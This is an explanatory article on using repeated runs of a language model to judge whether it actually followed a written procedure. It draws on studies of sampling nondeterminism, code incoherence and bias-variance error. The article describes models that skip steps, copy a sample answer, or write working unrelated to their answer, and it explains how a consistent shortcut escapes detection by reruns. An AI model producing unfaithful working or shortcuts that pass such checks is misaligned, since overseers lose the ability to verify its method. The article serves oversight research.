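# Rerunning a task to test whether an AI model followed a procedure

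## Why repeated runs can say something about method

Rerunning a task can help check whether an AI model used the method it was told to use. A fixed method applied to a fixed input has one result, so a model that follows the method should return that result every time. If ten attempts return six different results, something other than the method probably produced at least some of them. The check doesn't require access to the inside of the model or knowledge of the right answer. Its serious weakness is that it can miss a model that skips the method in the same way every time.

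A small calculation makes this concrete. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave it to several language models, the AI systems that produce text. The prompt supplies two numbers, x = 8 and y = 7, which it labels S1 and S2, and then five steps:

1. S3 = S1 + S2
2. S4 = S3 − S2
3. S5 = S4 − S2
4. S6 = S4 − S2
5. S7 = S2 + S5

The model must work through the steps in order, without skipping or optimising any, and return S7. The prompt includes a sample answer, 42, to show the format. Following the steps gives 15, 8, 1, 1 and finally 8.

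Now suppose the user sees only the number 8, as happens when a model runs inside a larger program. The answer is correct, but the user can't tell from it whether the model did the five steps. The procedure adds y and later subtracts it, so S7 always equals x, and a model could skip the steps and still be right every time by repeating the first input.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

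A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the process. The model reads the text so far and computes a raw score, z, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

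The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

Hydari and Iqbal give a customer-support example with four candidate tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate, which stands for looking up the customer's order, has a probability of 64% at temperature 1, so more than one run in three would begin with something else. With the same scores, its probability is 87% at temperature 0.5 and 45% at temperature 2.

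Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small difference between runs can grow. If a model writes "S3 = 16" in the opening task, it will probably use 16 in the remaining steps.

Identical inputs often give different outputs even at temperature 0, where most software always picks the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from one model at temperature 0 included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

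The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. A request's scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digit can flip the choice when the two top scores are nearly tied. When Thinking Machines replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

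This numerical noise affects some tokens more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. This helps explain why reruns can carry information about method. After the text "8 + 7 =", a competent model puts nearly all its probability on 15, so sampling and rounding will rarely change its answer. A model that produces a final number without working through the steps may spread its probability over many numbers, in which case its answers will vary between runs. How strongly this variation counts as evidence depends on the task.

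Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the setting from their requests unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Anyone who reruns a task on these models measures the spread at the provider's setting.

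### Ten runs of the same calculation

A *run* is one complete, independent attempt by a model at a task, started from the same input and settings as the others. A *procedure* is a method that someone told the model to use, specified well enough that a person could check each step. The five lines above are a procedure, but "think carefully" is too vague to be one.

A *slip* is an error in carrying out the procedure, such as one wrong addition in a long sum. A *guess* is an answer that the model gives without the procedure or any other stable basis, so it tends to change between runs. A *shortcut* is a stable method that the model uses instead of the procedure, such as recall or a rule of thumb.

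The table gives made-up answers to the opening task. The agreement rate is the share of runs that give the most common answer.

| What the model does | Answers in ten runs | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the procedure | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100% |
| Follows it, with slips | 8, 8, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 80% |
| Guesses | 8, 15, 12, 1, 8, 42, 7, 22, 15, 8 | 30% |
| Shortcut: returns x | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100% |
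| Shortcut: copies the sample answer | 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 42 | 100% |

The model gets the 9 in the second row if it adds 8 and 7 to make 16 but does everything else correctly. The 7 comes from a wrong subtraction in step 2. If a model follows a short procedure and sometimes slips, most runs still give the right answer, whereas guesses are more scattered. This difference shrinks as procedures get longer, because a model with many chances to slip can produce answers as scattered as guesses.

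Returning x produces the same ten answers as following the procedure, so rerunning the task on this input can't distinguish them, however many times it is done. Copying the sample answer also gives the same answer every time, but anyone who knows the right answer would immediately see that it is wrong.

The real outputs that Panda and colleagues print for this task are less tidy. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b returned only 8. Mistral-7B returned 12, wrote an explanation that correctly arrives at 8, and then gave 12 again, so its written steps were clearly not the source of its answer. Olmo-3-7B's output includes the answer 42 in one passage and complete, correct working that ends in 8 in another. The 42 may come from the prompt's sample answer, but one output cannot establish that. Reruns would help, since 42 should keep appearing if the model copied it but not if it guessed.

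### Reliability and validity

People who design psychological and educational tests have long distinguished reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it on the same thing under the same conditions gives about the same result. It is valid if it measures what its user thinks it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is highly reliable, even though every reading is wrong.

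In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and random error E, or X = T + E. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. The true score is the part of the observed score that would recur on every occasion, so it includes a scale's constant two-kilo error, which no number of repeat weighings will reveal.

Rerunning a model is like weighing something repeatedly. Guesses and occasional slips act like random measurement error, so they show up as disagreement between runs. A shortcut acts like a scale that is always off by two kilos. If it produces the same wrong answer in every run, the result is a self-consistent error, which comparing the runs cannot reveal.

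Reruns are useful because a measure can be reliable without being valid, but it can't be fully valid if its results scatter. Disagreement between runs is therefore evidence that something went wrong in at least some of them, though it may be only a slip. If the runs agree, the model may or may not have followed the procedure.

### Scoring a detector: AUROC

Researchers who use disagreement between runs as a warning sign need to know how well it separates bad cases from good ones. A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

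Suppose a tester runs a model ten times on each of six tasks and uses the share of runs that depart from the most common answer as the warning score. The model skipped the procedure on three tasks, which scored 0.7, 0.5 and 0, and followed it on the other three, which scored 0.2, 0.1 and 0. There are nine ways to pair a skipped task with a followed one. The skipped tasks that scored 0.7 and 0.5 are each higher than all three followed tasks, so the skipped task is higher in six pairs. The skipped task that scored 0 is lower in two pairs and tied in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 6.5/9, or about 0.72.

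The result depends on what the tester counts as bad. Suppose the skipped task with a score of 0 used a shortcut, like returning x, that happened to give the right answer. Suppose also that the other two skipped tasks gave wrong answers and all the followed ones gave right answers. If "bad" means a wrong answer, there are two bad cases and four good ones. Both bad cases score higher than every good one, so the AUROC is 1. The detector is then perfect at finding wrong answers, although it is mediocre at finding skipped procedures on the same sixty runs.

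Most published studies use correctness as the label because it is much easier to check than whether the model followed the procedure. But correctness is only a proxy, and a detector's score for predicting it does not show how well the detector identifies runs that followed the procedure.

### How often models depart from a written procedure

Models can fail at even very simple written procedures. Panda and colleagues generated 55,000 tasks like the opening one and gave them to 15 models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each procedure has 5 to 95 steps, and each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. A small program computes the right result. The main measure is first-answer accuracy, the share of tasks on which the first answer in the output matches that result after rounding to three decimal places.

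Average first-answer accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. It also fell when steps used values from further back in the procedure. Giving credit for a correct answer anywhere in the output hardly changed the average, so models rarely corrected a wrong first answer.

The fall from 63% success over 5 steps to 20% over 95 does not fit a single slip rate. If every step had the same independent chance of success, 63% over 5 steps would imply about 91% per step, and a model with that rate would complete 95 steps less than once in a thousand attempts. The average mixes strong models with ones that fail almost everywhere, and easy additions with hard multiplications, so the curve alone cannot show how much of the loss comes from slips.

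The share of outputs with a readable answer dropped by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, so part of the fall in accuracy reflects missing answers. Panda and colleagues also counted the steps in the visible working and found that more outputs stopped early as procedures got longer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of outputs with the required number of steps fell by 57 percentage points. The step count is rough, though. For example, Olmo-3-7B's correct working on the opening task labels the two inputs as steps, which gives seven steps for a five-step procedure.

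Premature answers are the failure most relevant to the question of method. gpt-oss-120b frequently gave its answer at the start of the output, often with no intermediate steps, although the prompt had asked for all of them. It also had the highest overall accuracy of the 15 models, at 60%. That accuracy cannot show whether it computed the steps without printing them or reached its answers in some other way.

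A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model skipped the procedure. Some of the multiplication tasks have results as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and a model that did every step but rounded along the way would still not match the correct answer.

Panda and colleagues used one run per task at temperature 0, so their benchmark measures execution, through accuracy and visible steps, but not variation between runs. They treat temperature 0 as deterministic, but they ran the models in batches on vLLM, a software library whose output, according to Thinking Machines, still varies at that setting. A second run might therefore have changed some of the answers. They also tested no commercial frontier models, so the percentages may be quite different for the strongest systems now in use.

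## What disagreement between runs proves and what it only suggests

If a task has exactly one correct output and two runs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the model or procedure. Reruns can also make it seem more or less likely that the model skipped the procedure, but they cannot prove that it did.

Disagreement between runs also gives a minimum error rate. Only one of the different answers can be correct, so at best the runs with the most common answer are right and the rest are wrong. The share of wrong runs is therefore at least 1 minus the agreement rate. In the made-up data for the opening task, the guessing model gave its most common answer in three of ten runs, so at least seven of its answers must be wrong. Agreement doesn't limit how many runs can be wrong. For the model that copied 42 every time, the minimum is zero, but all ten answers were wrong.

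### Incoherence in generated code

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of error based on this argument. In software testing, an oracle is a trusted way to tell whether an output is correct, and people who ask a model for a program usually don't have one. Valentin and colleagues ran several generated programs on the same inputs and compared the outputs. Comparing the programs' text wouldn't help much, because two correct programs can look quite different.

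A model's incoherence on a task, I, is the probability that two programs it writes independently for the same description return different outputs on a randomly chosen input. Its error, E, is the probability that one such program returns a wrong output. The two are related by a simple bound:

I ≤ 2E

When two programs differ on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that they differ is therefore at most the sum of their probabilities of being wrong. Both programs come from the same model, so each of those probabilities equals E and the sum is 2E. This means the error is at least half the incoherence. If pairs of programs differ on 12% of inputs, at least 6% of the model's outputs are wrong.

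The measure therefore produces no false positives. A model that never errs on a task has E = 0, so I must also be 0. A single observed difference thus proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, though it doesn't show which of the two programs is wrong.

The guarantee holds only if the task has one correct output. "Round to the nearest whole number" doesn't specify how to round 2.5, so one program may return 2 and another 3 while both follow the description. Valentin and colleagues list ambiguous descriptions and faulty reference solutions among the threats to their results. Outside programming, harmless differences in wording or format also count as disagreements unless the tester removes them before comparing outputs.

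The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval (164 tasks) and MBPP (426 tasks). For each task, a model wrote ten programs at temperature 0.6, and the researchers compared randomly chosen pairs of them on 1,000 generated inputs. They used the benchmarks' reference solutions only to score the method. The detection rate, meaning the share of tasks with some wrong outputs on which the programs also disagreed, averaged 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, so the method missed about a third of the tasks with errors.

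Errors were less common on tasks where no comparison found a difference. The average error on those tasks was 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. But a user who trusted agreement on MBPP would still have accepted wrong outputs almost one time in five.

Generating more programs and raising the temperature both improved detection. With GPT-4o, two programs per task caught 40% of the flawed MBPP tasks, ten caught 72% and fifty caught 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the rate from 54% to 81%, presumably because the model repeated the same errors less often.

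The averages hide large differences between models. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, gives the figures for each model. On HumanEval, incoherence detected 92% of the flawed tasks for LLaMA 3 8B, which had the highest error of the 16 models, but only 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the lowest. The detection rate doesn't fall steadily as models improve, though. DeepSeek-Coder R1 had nearly as little error as Claude 4 Sonnet, and its detection rate was 75%.

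Incoherence also sets a low floor on error. Average incoherence on MBPP was 12%, which guarantees an error of at least 6%, while the actual error was 30%. For tasks with a single answer, such as the opening calculation, the agreement rate gives a tighter floor. Of the 45 pairs among the guessing model's ten answers, 41 differ, and half of that share gives a minimum error of 46%. The agreement rate of 30% means that at least 70% of the answers are wrong.

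A long series of agreements places an upper limit on incoherence, but no number of agreements places one on error. If 59 fresh pairs of programs, each tested on a fresh input, all agree, the tester can be 95% confident that incoherence is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

### Wrong answers from runs that followed the procedure

All these figures are about correctness. A model can follow a procedure faithfully and still give a wrong answer if it slips, and the chance of that grows with the number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, then a run of t steps is right with probability

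pᵗ

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to explain why models that handle single steps almost perfectly fail at long tasks. With a slip rate of 0.5% per step, p is 0.995. A model that faithfully executes 40 steps is then right in 0.995⁴⁰ = 82% of runs, and one that executes 200 steps is right in 0.995²⁰⁰ = 37%. Half the runs go wrong when the task is ln(0.5)/ln(0.995), or about 138, steps long.

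Five faithful runs of the 40-step procedure contain 200 steps, so the chance that all five are free of errors is also 37%. In the other 63% of cases, at least one run contains an error, and the tester sees disagreement unless the errors coincide or cancel out. With 200 steps per run, even two faithful runs will differ about 87% of the time.

To measure execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The method was fixed and the model had all the information it needed. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes many failures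 on long tasks to accumulated execution errors, including on tasks such as restructuring a program, where the plan may be trivial.

The assumption of a constant slip rate was wrong for these models, whose accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen proportion of the earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though each turn was scored only on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly. One slip therefore made further slips more likely. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show this effect.

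Models that reason also slipped much less. Sinha and colleagues found that the longest list of words each model could total in one turn with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, these lengths imply roughly one slip in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A faithful 200-step run would then be right 98% of the time for GPT-5 and 69% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a disagreement between runs would be quite ordinary for Gemini 2.5 Pro but hard to explain by slips for GPT-5. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones probably slip less on such sums.

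The slip rate also depends on the kind of step. In the benchmark of written procedures, Panda and colleagues found that accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. A tester who measures how often a model slips on additions therefore learns little about how often it will slip in a procedure with many divisions.

More outputs in that benchmark also stopped early as procedures got longer. A wrong answer on a long procedure may therefore come from a mistake in working that is otherwise complete or from missing steps, and you can't tell which from the answer alone.

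### The shape of the spread

The spread of answers can help separate these explanations. A slip can occur at any step and take many forms, so slips tend to produce many different wrong answers, each rare. The result is one common answer with a few scattered errors around it, like the single 9 and single 7 in the made-up runs of the opening task.

A model that guesses has no calculation to make its answers agree across runs. It will probably favor a few plausible candidates, such as a round number, one of the inputs or the sample answer in the prompt, and several of these will appear more than once. If a model takes a shortcut, its answers cluster on a single value, with even fewer stray answers than if it followed the procedure when the shortcut has fewer steps where it can make a mistake.

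Repeated minority answers can therefore be more informative than the agreement rate. A faithful model that gets the 200-step procedure right in 37% of runs has almost the same agreement rate as a guesser that spreads its answers 40/30/20/10 over four values. But in ten runs, the faithful model might produce one answer four times and six other answers once each, while the guesser might produce its four answers four, three, two and one times.

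There are exceptions, and a tester can often spot them by reading the procedure:

- An unclear step can give two peaks without any guessing. If step 12 says to round and doesn't say how, some runs may round up and others down, and all of them follow the instructions.
- Slips cannot scatter when few answers are possible. If the procedure ends in "approve" or "reject", every slip that changes the result produces the same wrong answer.
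- Some steps leave no trace in the answer. Step 4 of the opening task computes S6, which no later step uses, so a model can get it wrong or leave it out and still return 8.

### Five runs and three explanations

Bayes' rule combines these considerations by multiplying the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the observed result under that explanation, then dividing each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1. The numbers below are made up, and the calculation assumes that the model uses the same method in all five runs of a given task.

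Before seeing any runs, the tester believes there is a 70% chance that the model executes the procedure, a 20% chance that it guesses and a 10% chance that it takes a shortcut. A model that executes the procedure gives its main answer in 95% of runs, because it has a 0.5% chance of slipping at each of about ten steps. A model that takes a shortcut gives its main answer in 98% of runs. A model that guesses gives four different answers, in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of runs.

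| | Executes | Guesses | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance that all five runs agree | 0.95⁵ = 0.774 | 0.4⁵ + 0.3⁵ + 0.2⁵ + 0.1⁵ = 0.013 | 0.98⁵ = 0.904 |
| Chance of any disagreement | 0.226 | 0.987 | 0.096 |
| Prior × chance of disagreement | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.010 |
| **Probability after disagreement** | **43%** | **54%** | **3%** |
| Prior × chance that all agree | 0.542 | 0.003 | 0.090 |
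| **Probability after five equal answers** | **85%** | **0.4%** | **14%** |

The products for disagreement add up to 0.365, so the probability that the model guessed, given that its runs disagree, is 0.197/0.365, or 54%. Disagreement is about 4.4 times as likely from a model that guesses as from one that executes the procedure, but execution was 3.5 times as likely as guessing to begin with, so the probabilities of guessing and execution end up fairly close. Concluding from disagreement that the model guessed would be wrong almost half the time.

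If all five runs agree, the tester can practically rule out guessing. The probability that the model took a shortcut rises from 10% to 14%, because a shortcut is slightly more likely than faithful execution to give the same answer five times.

"Any disagreement" covers two very different results. In the first, four of five runs agree and one differs. The probability of this is 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 = 0.204 for a model that executes the procedure and 0.112 for one that guesses. Combined with the priors, these figures give an 82% probability of execution and 13% of guessing, so a single differing answer leaves the tester more confident in execution than before the runs. In the second, no answer appears more than three times. The probability of this is only 0.023 for a model that executes the procedure but 0.875 for one that guesses, which raises the probability of guessing to 92%.

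The length of the procedure changes the conclusions even more. The next table uses the same priors, guesser and shortcut, but applies the 0.5% slip rate to longer procedures. Each cell gives the probabilities of execution, guessing and a shortcut, in that order.

| Faithful runs that give the main answer | After any disagreement | After five equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (about 10 steps) | 43% / 54% / 3% | 85% / 0.4% / 14% |
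| 82% (40 steps) | 68% / 30% / 1% | 73% / 0.7% / 26% |
| 37% (200 steps) | 77% / 22% / 1% | 5% / 3% / 93% |

At 200 steps, disagreement barely changes the initial 20% probability that the model is guessing, because nearly every set of faithful runs would also disagree. Agreement suggests a shortcut, since a faithful model would give the same answer five times less than 1% of the time, while a shortcut would do so 90% of the time. But the tester may have overestimated the slip rate, for example because the model passed the arithmetic to a calculator. The result doesn't mean much until the tester has an estimate of how often the model slips on steps of this kind.

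### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Since comparing runs reveals only the errors that vary, its usefulness depends on how a model's errors divide between those that vary and those that repeat. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this with a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how far individual attempts stray from that average. The main quantity in the paper is the variance share, the sum of the variances over all questions divided by the sum of the errors. Hägele and colleagues call it "error-incoherence", which differs from the incoherence of generated programs. A share of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a share of 1 means its errors cancel out on average.

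Their coding experiment shows how error splits into squared bias and variance. A model tries to fix a software bug, and automatic tests check the result. Suppose the model's code passes a certain test in 24 of 30 runs, for an average score of 0.8 out of 1. The error is 0.2, the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance share of the error is 0.16/0.2, or 80%. If the code passes in only 6 of 30 runs, the variance is again 0.16, but the error is 0.8 and the share drops to 20%. For a single test that the code sometimes fails, the variance share always equals the pass rate.

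For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version of the split based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They report similar results with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a model's answer and the truth. The Brier version also explains the bound on incoherence. When each run commits to one answer, a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, so the average error is 2E. The variance works out to be exactly the probability that two independent runs differ, which is I. Substituting both into the decomposition gives

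2E = bias² + I

I can never exceed 2E, because the squared bias cannot be negative. The gap between them comes from error that repeats across runs. When the equation is applied to the averages that Valentin and colleagues report, variance accounts for about 20% of the error on MBPP and 27% on HumanEval, so most of the error in those programs repeated. Some of it may come from faulty reference solutions in the benchmarks, which cause the same correct output to be marked wrong every time.

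### Longer reasoning and the variance share

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge), questions about AI safety, and the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and made three attempts with each, so part of the variance there comes from changes in the input. The safety and coding attempts repeated the same input.

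Hägele and colleagues then sorted the questions by how much the models wrote, or how many actions they took, before answering. The variance share rose with length across the tasks and models. Harder questions tend to take longer, so difficulty could have caused the rise. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at their median length. The two halves had similar accuracy, but the longer attempts had a clearly higher variance share.

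The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer attempts vary more, but rejects the conclusion about models drawn from this comparison. It argues that for many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can, so the extra variation might come from the questions, whatever model answers them. Either way, the correlation is useful to someone who reruns tasks, because it indicates where errors are likely to show up as disagreement.

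Another critique on the forum, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that a model can have a high variance share and almost no error, and that a broken model which always gives the same output counts as perfectly coherent. Both points follow from the definition. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, distinguishes the overall error rate, which AI companies work hard to reduce, from the contribution of variance to it, which they hardly try to influence. A tester needs to know both the error rate and the variance share. If the variance share is 80%, reruns can expose most of the error, but the share doesn't show whether the model errs on one task in two or one in a thousand.

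Using 320 o4-mini attempts per GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues formed groups of up to 32 and averaged the probabilities within each group. Variance fell in proportion to the group size, as theory predicts, but bias stayed the same, so averaging removed only the errors that reruns could have exposed.

They also found that about 30 attempts were enough for stable averages over a whole benchmark, though not necessarily for a single question. Someone who reruns one task ten times will therefore get only a rough idea of how the model's errors on that task divide.

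If the pattern carries over to written procedures, reruns should catch a larger share of the errors on long ones. But runs that follow the procedure also disagree most when it is long, so the tester will find more errors and have a harder time telling what caused them. The Hot Mess experiments can't show the cause because they score only outcomes. Under this scoring, a model that picks the right option by a rule of thumb has no error, while one that works through every step and makes a mistake at the end adds to the variance.

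Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that instructions from early in a long run lose their influence on later decisions, and predicts that this accounts for most of the variance. The post offers no data, but it proposes repeating the relevant instructions just before the point where runs go wrong, a test that would suit written procedures well. If the answers then converge, the model had probably lost track of the procedure. If they stay scattered, slips in the individual steps are the more likely explanation.

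## Setting up reruns so that differences mean something

Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model's method. A database may change between attempts, an instruction may have two reasonable readings, or the tester may compare parts of the output that the procedure never specified. Agreement can be just as misleading, for example if a server stores the first answer and returns it for every later run. Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to diagnose afterwards.

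### What to compare

Before the first run, the tester should mark which parts of the output the procedure fixes. The opening task fixes the number S7, and also S3 to S6 because the prompt requires the model to work through every step. The wording around the numbers is free. A procedure for sorting complaints might fix the label and leave the explanation free, while a laboratory checklist might fix only the order of the steps. Differences in the free parts are benign variance, meaning they aren't evidence that the model departed from the procedure.

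Whether a difference is harmless depends on the instruction. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both acceptable birthplaces for Richard Feynman, but only the first is acceptable if the procedure requires the borough. A tester who waits until after seeing the outputs to mark which parts must stay the same will be tempted to call an awkward difference harmless.

Comparing intermediate values makes the check stricter. A model that simply returns x gets S7 right, but to pass, it would also have to print 15, 8, 1 and 1 for the earlier steps. Even then, the model may not have used the printed steps to get its answer, as Mistral-7B's output for this task showed.

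The model should write out its working before giving its answer. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and compared only the letters, which made it easy to tell whether two answers matched. Their prompt asked for the letter before the explanation, and in most experiments they cut the output off after three tokens. That suited a study of consistency, but a model that has to answer before it can write anything down has little chance to carry out a long procedure, so its reruns would be weak evidence of whether it can follow one.

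### What to rerun

Suppose a model writes a short program for the opening task and the program prints 8. Running the program nine more times will print 8 every time, even if all it does is print 8. The tester has to go back to the point where the model chose how to do the task and have it write the program again. Valentin and colleagues did this when they collected ten programs per task.

If an agent reuses the same plan in every run, the reruns measure how reliably it carries out that plan, but not whether it would choose the same plan again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. In one experiment, each agent wrote a plan once and reused it in every run.

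### Keeping the runs independent

An agent's behavior depends on more than the user's request. Hydari and Iqbal describe its state as the goal, the conversation so far, the contents of memory, the available tools and the outside environment. Two runs repeat the same task only if all of these match at the start, and they are independent only if nothing from one run carries over to the next.

Leaks between runs create false agreement. If the second attempt takes place in the same conversation, the model can read its first answer. An agent with long-term memory may retrieve that answer, and a coding agent may find the file the previous run left on disk. Some services may also cache answers, and Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models because their providers may do this without disclosing it. The guessing model in the earlier five-run example gives the same answer in all five runs only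 about 1% of the time, but with such a cache it would do so every time.

Reusing a random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, also reproduces the same output if everything else is fixed. Each run therefore needs its own seed, which the tester should record. Prompt caching is usually harmless because it saves only the model's internal calculations for text it has already read, and the model still generates a new answer. To check quickly for a cache of whole answers or a fixed seed, the tester can request a 300-word story twice at temperature 1. Identical stories would strongly suggest that one of the two is present.

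Other faults create false disagreement. An agent that looks up a price on Monday and again on Tuesday may report two different numbers even though it followed the same procedure both times. Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots of the environment, mock tools or recorded tool outputs, along with a frozen copy of the retrieved documents and memory. Recordings cover only the calls the agent made the first time, so an agent that takes a different route needs a working copy of the database.

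Even cosmetic changes to a desktop can affect how consistently an agent succeeds. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues replaced two of three ordinary runs with runs on desktops that had a different cursor size, dock position, icon theme and time zone, none of which changed the tasks. The share of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5's share fell from 45% to 42%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. Resetting a computer-use agent should therefore mean restoring the whole machine, not just deleting its files.

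### Choosing a temperature

Many people set the temperature to 0 when they want repeatable results. For finding guesses, this is usually a mistake.

The guessing model in the earlier example gives four answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Suppose these are its probabilities at temperature 1 and that it chooses the answer in a single token. At temperature T, the softmax formula makes each probability proportional to p^(1/T), with the following results:

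| Temperature | Probability of the favorite answer | Chance that five runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 76% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 0, the model gives the same answer on every run, but that answer is still a guess, with no better basis than an answer at temperature 1.

Pinhanez and colleagues measured this effect on general-knowledge questions, counting an answer as consistent if it appeared in at least nine of ten runs. For Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small model, 22% of questions had a consistent wrong answer at temperature 0.3, but only 7% did at temperature 1. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.5% to 61.6%, so most of the errors that showed up as disagreement at the higher temperature were already present at the lower one.

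The higher temperature also raised the share of false alarms, questions on which the model's most common answer was right but its runs disagreed, from 7% to 21%. It didn't help with some larger models. Mixtral-8x7B gave consistent wrong answers to 29% of questions at all three temperatures tested, so sampling could not reveal those errors. These figures are about correctness, but sampling would also miss a shortcut that the model took every time.

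Very high temperatures cause slips even when a model is following the procedure. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens at a step, and the right one has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1. At temperature 2, that probability falls to about 97%, so a model faithfully carrying out ten such steps would make at least one error in about 27% of runs. Temperature 1 is a sensible starting point, and some current models allow no other setting. A tester who wants to know how a deployed system behaves should use that system's temperature.

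### What still varies at temperature 0

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs either, because rounding still varies with the server's load.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 chat requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and then again under a normal server load. The two responses to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But once one token differed, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching text.

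The experiments in *Beyond Reproducibility* help explain why the texts matched for so long. The researchers ran each setting 50 times on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The raw scores varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but softmax does not pass the variation on evenly. With two candidate tokens, a small change d in the difference between their scores changes the probability by about

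p(1 − p) × d

If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025, while a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001.

Rounding noise is a poor substitute for sampling, though. At temperature 0, it changes the choice only if it reverses the order of the top two tokens. For the model that guesses 40/30/20/10, the gap between the first two scores is ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. Shifts that large seem to be rare, so the guess would nearly always look stable. In the same experiments, only about 1% of the probabilities studied moved by as much as 5 percentage points over 50 runs, and a 5-point move at a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of 0.2 in the gap between scores.

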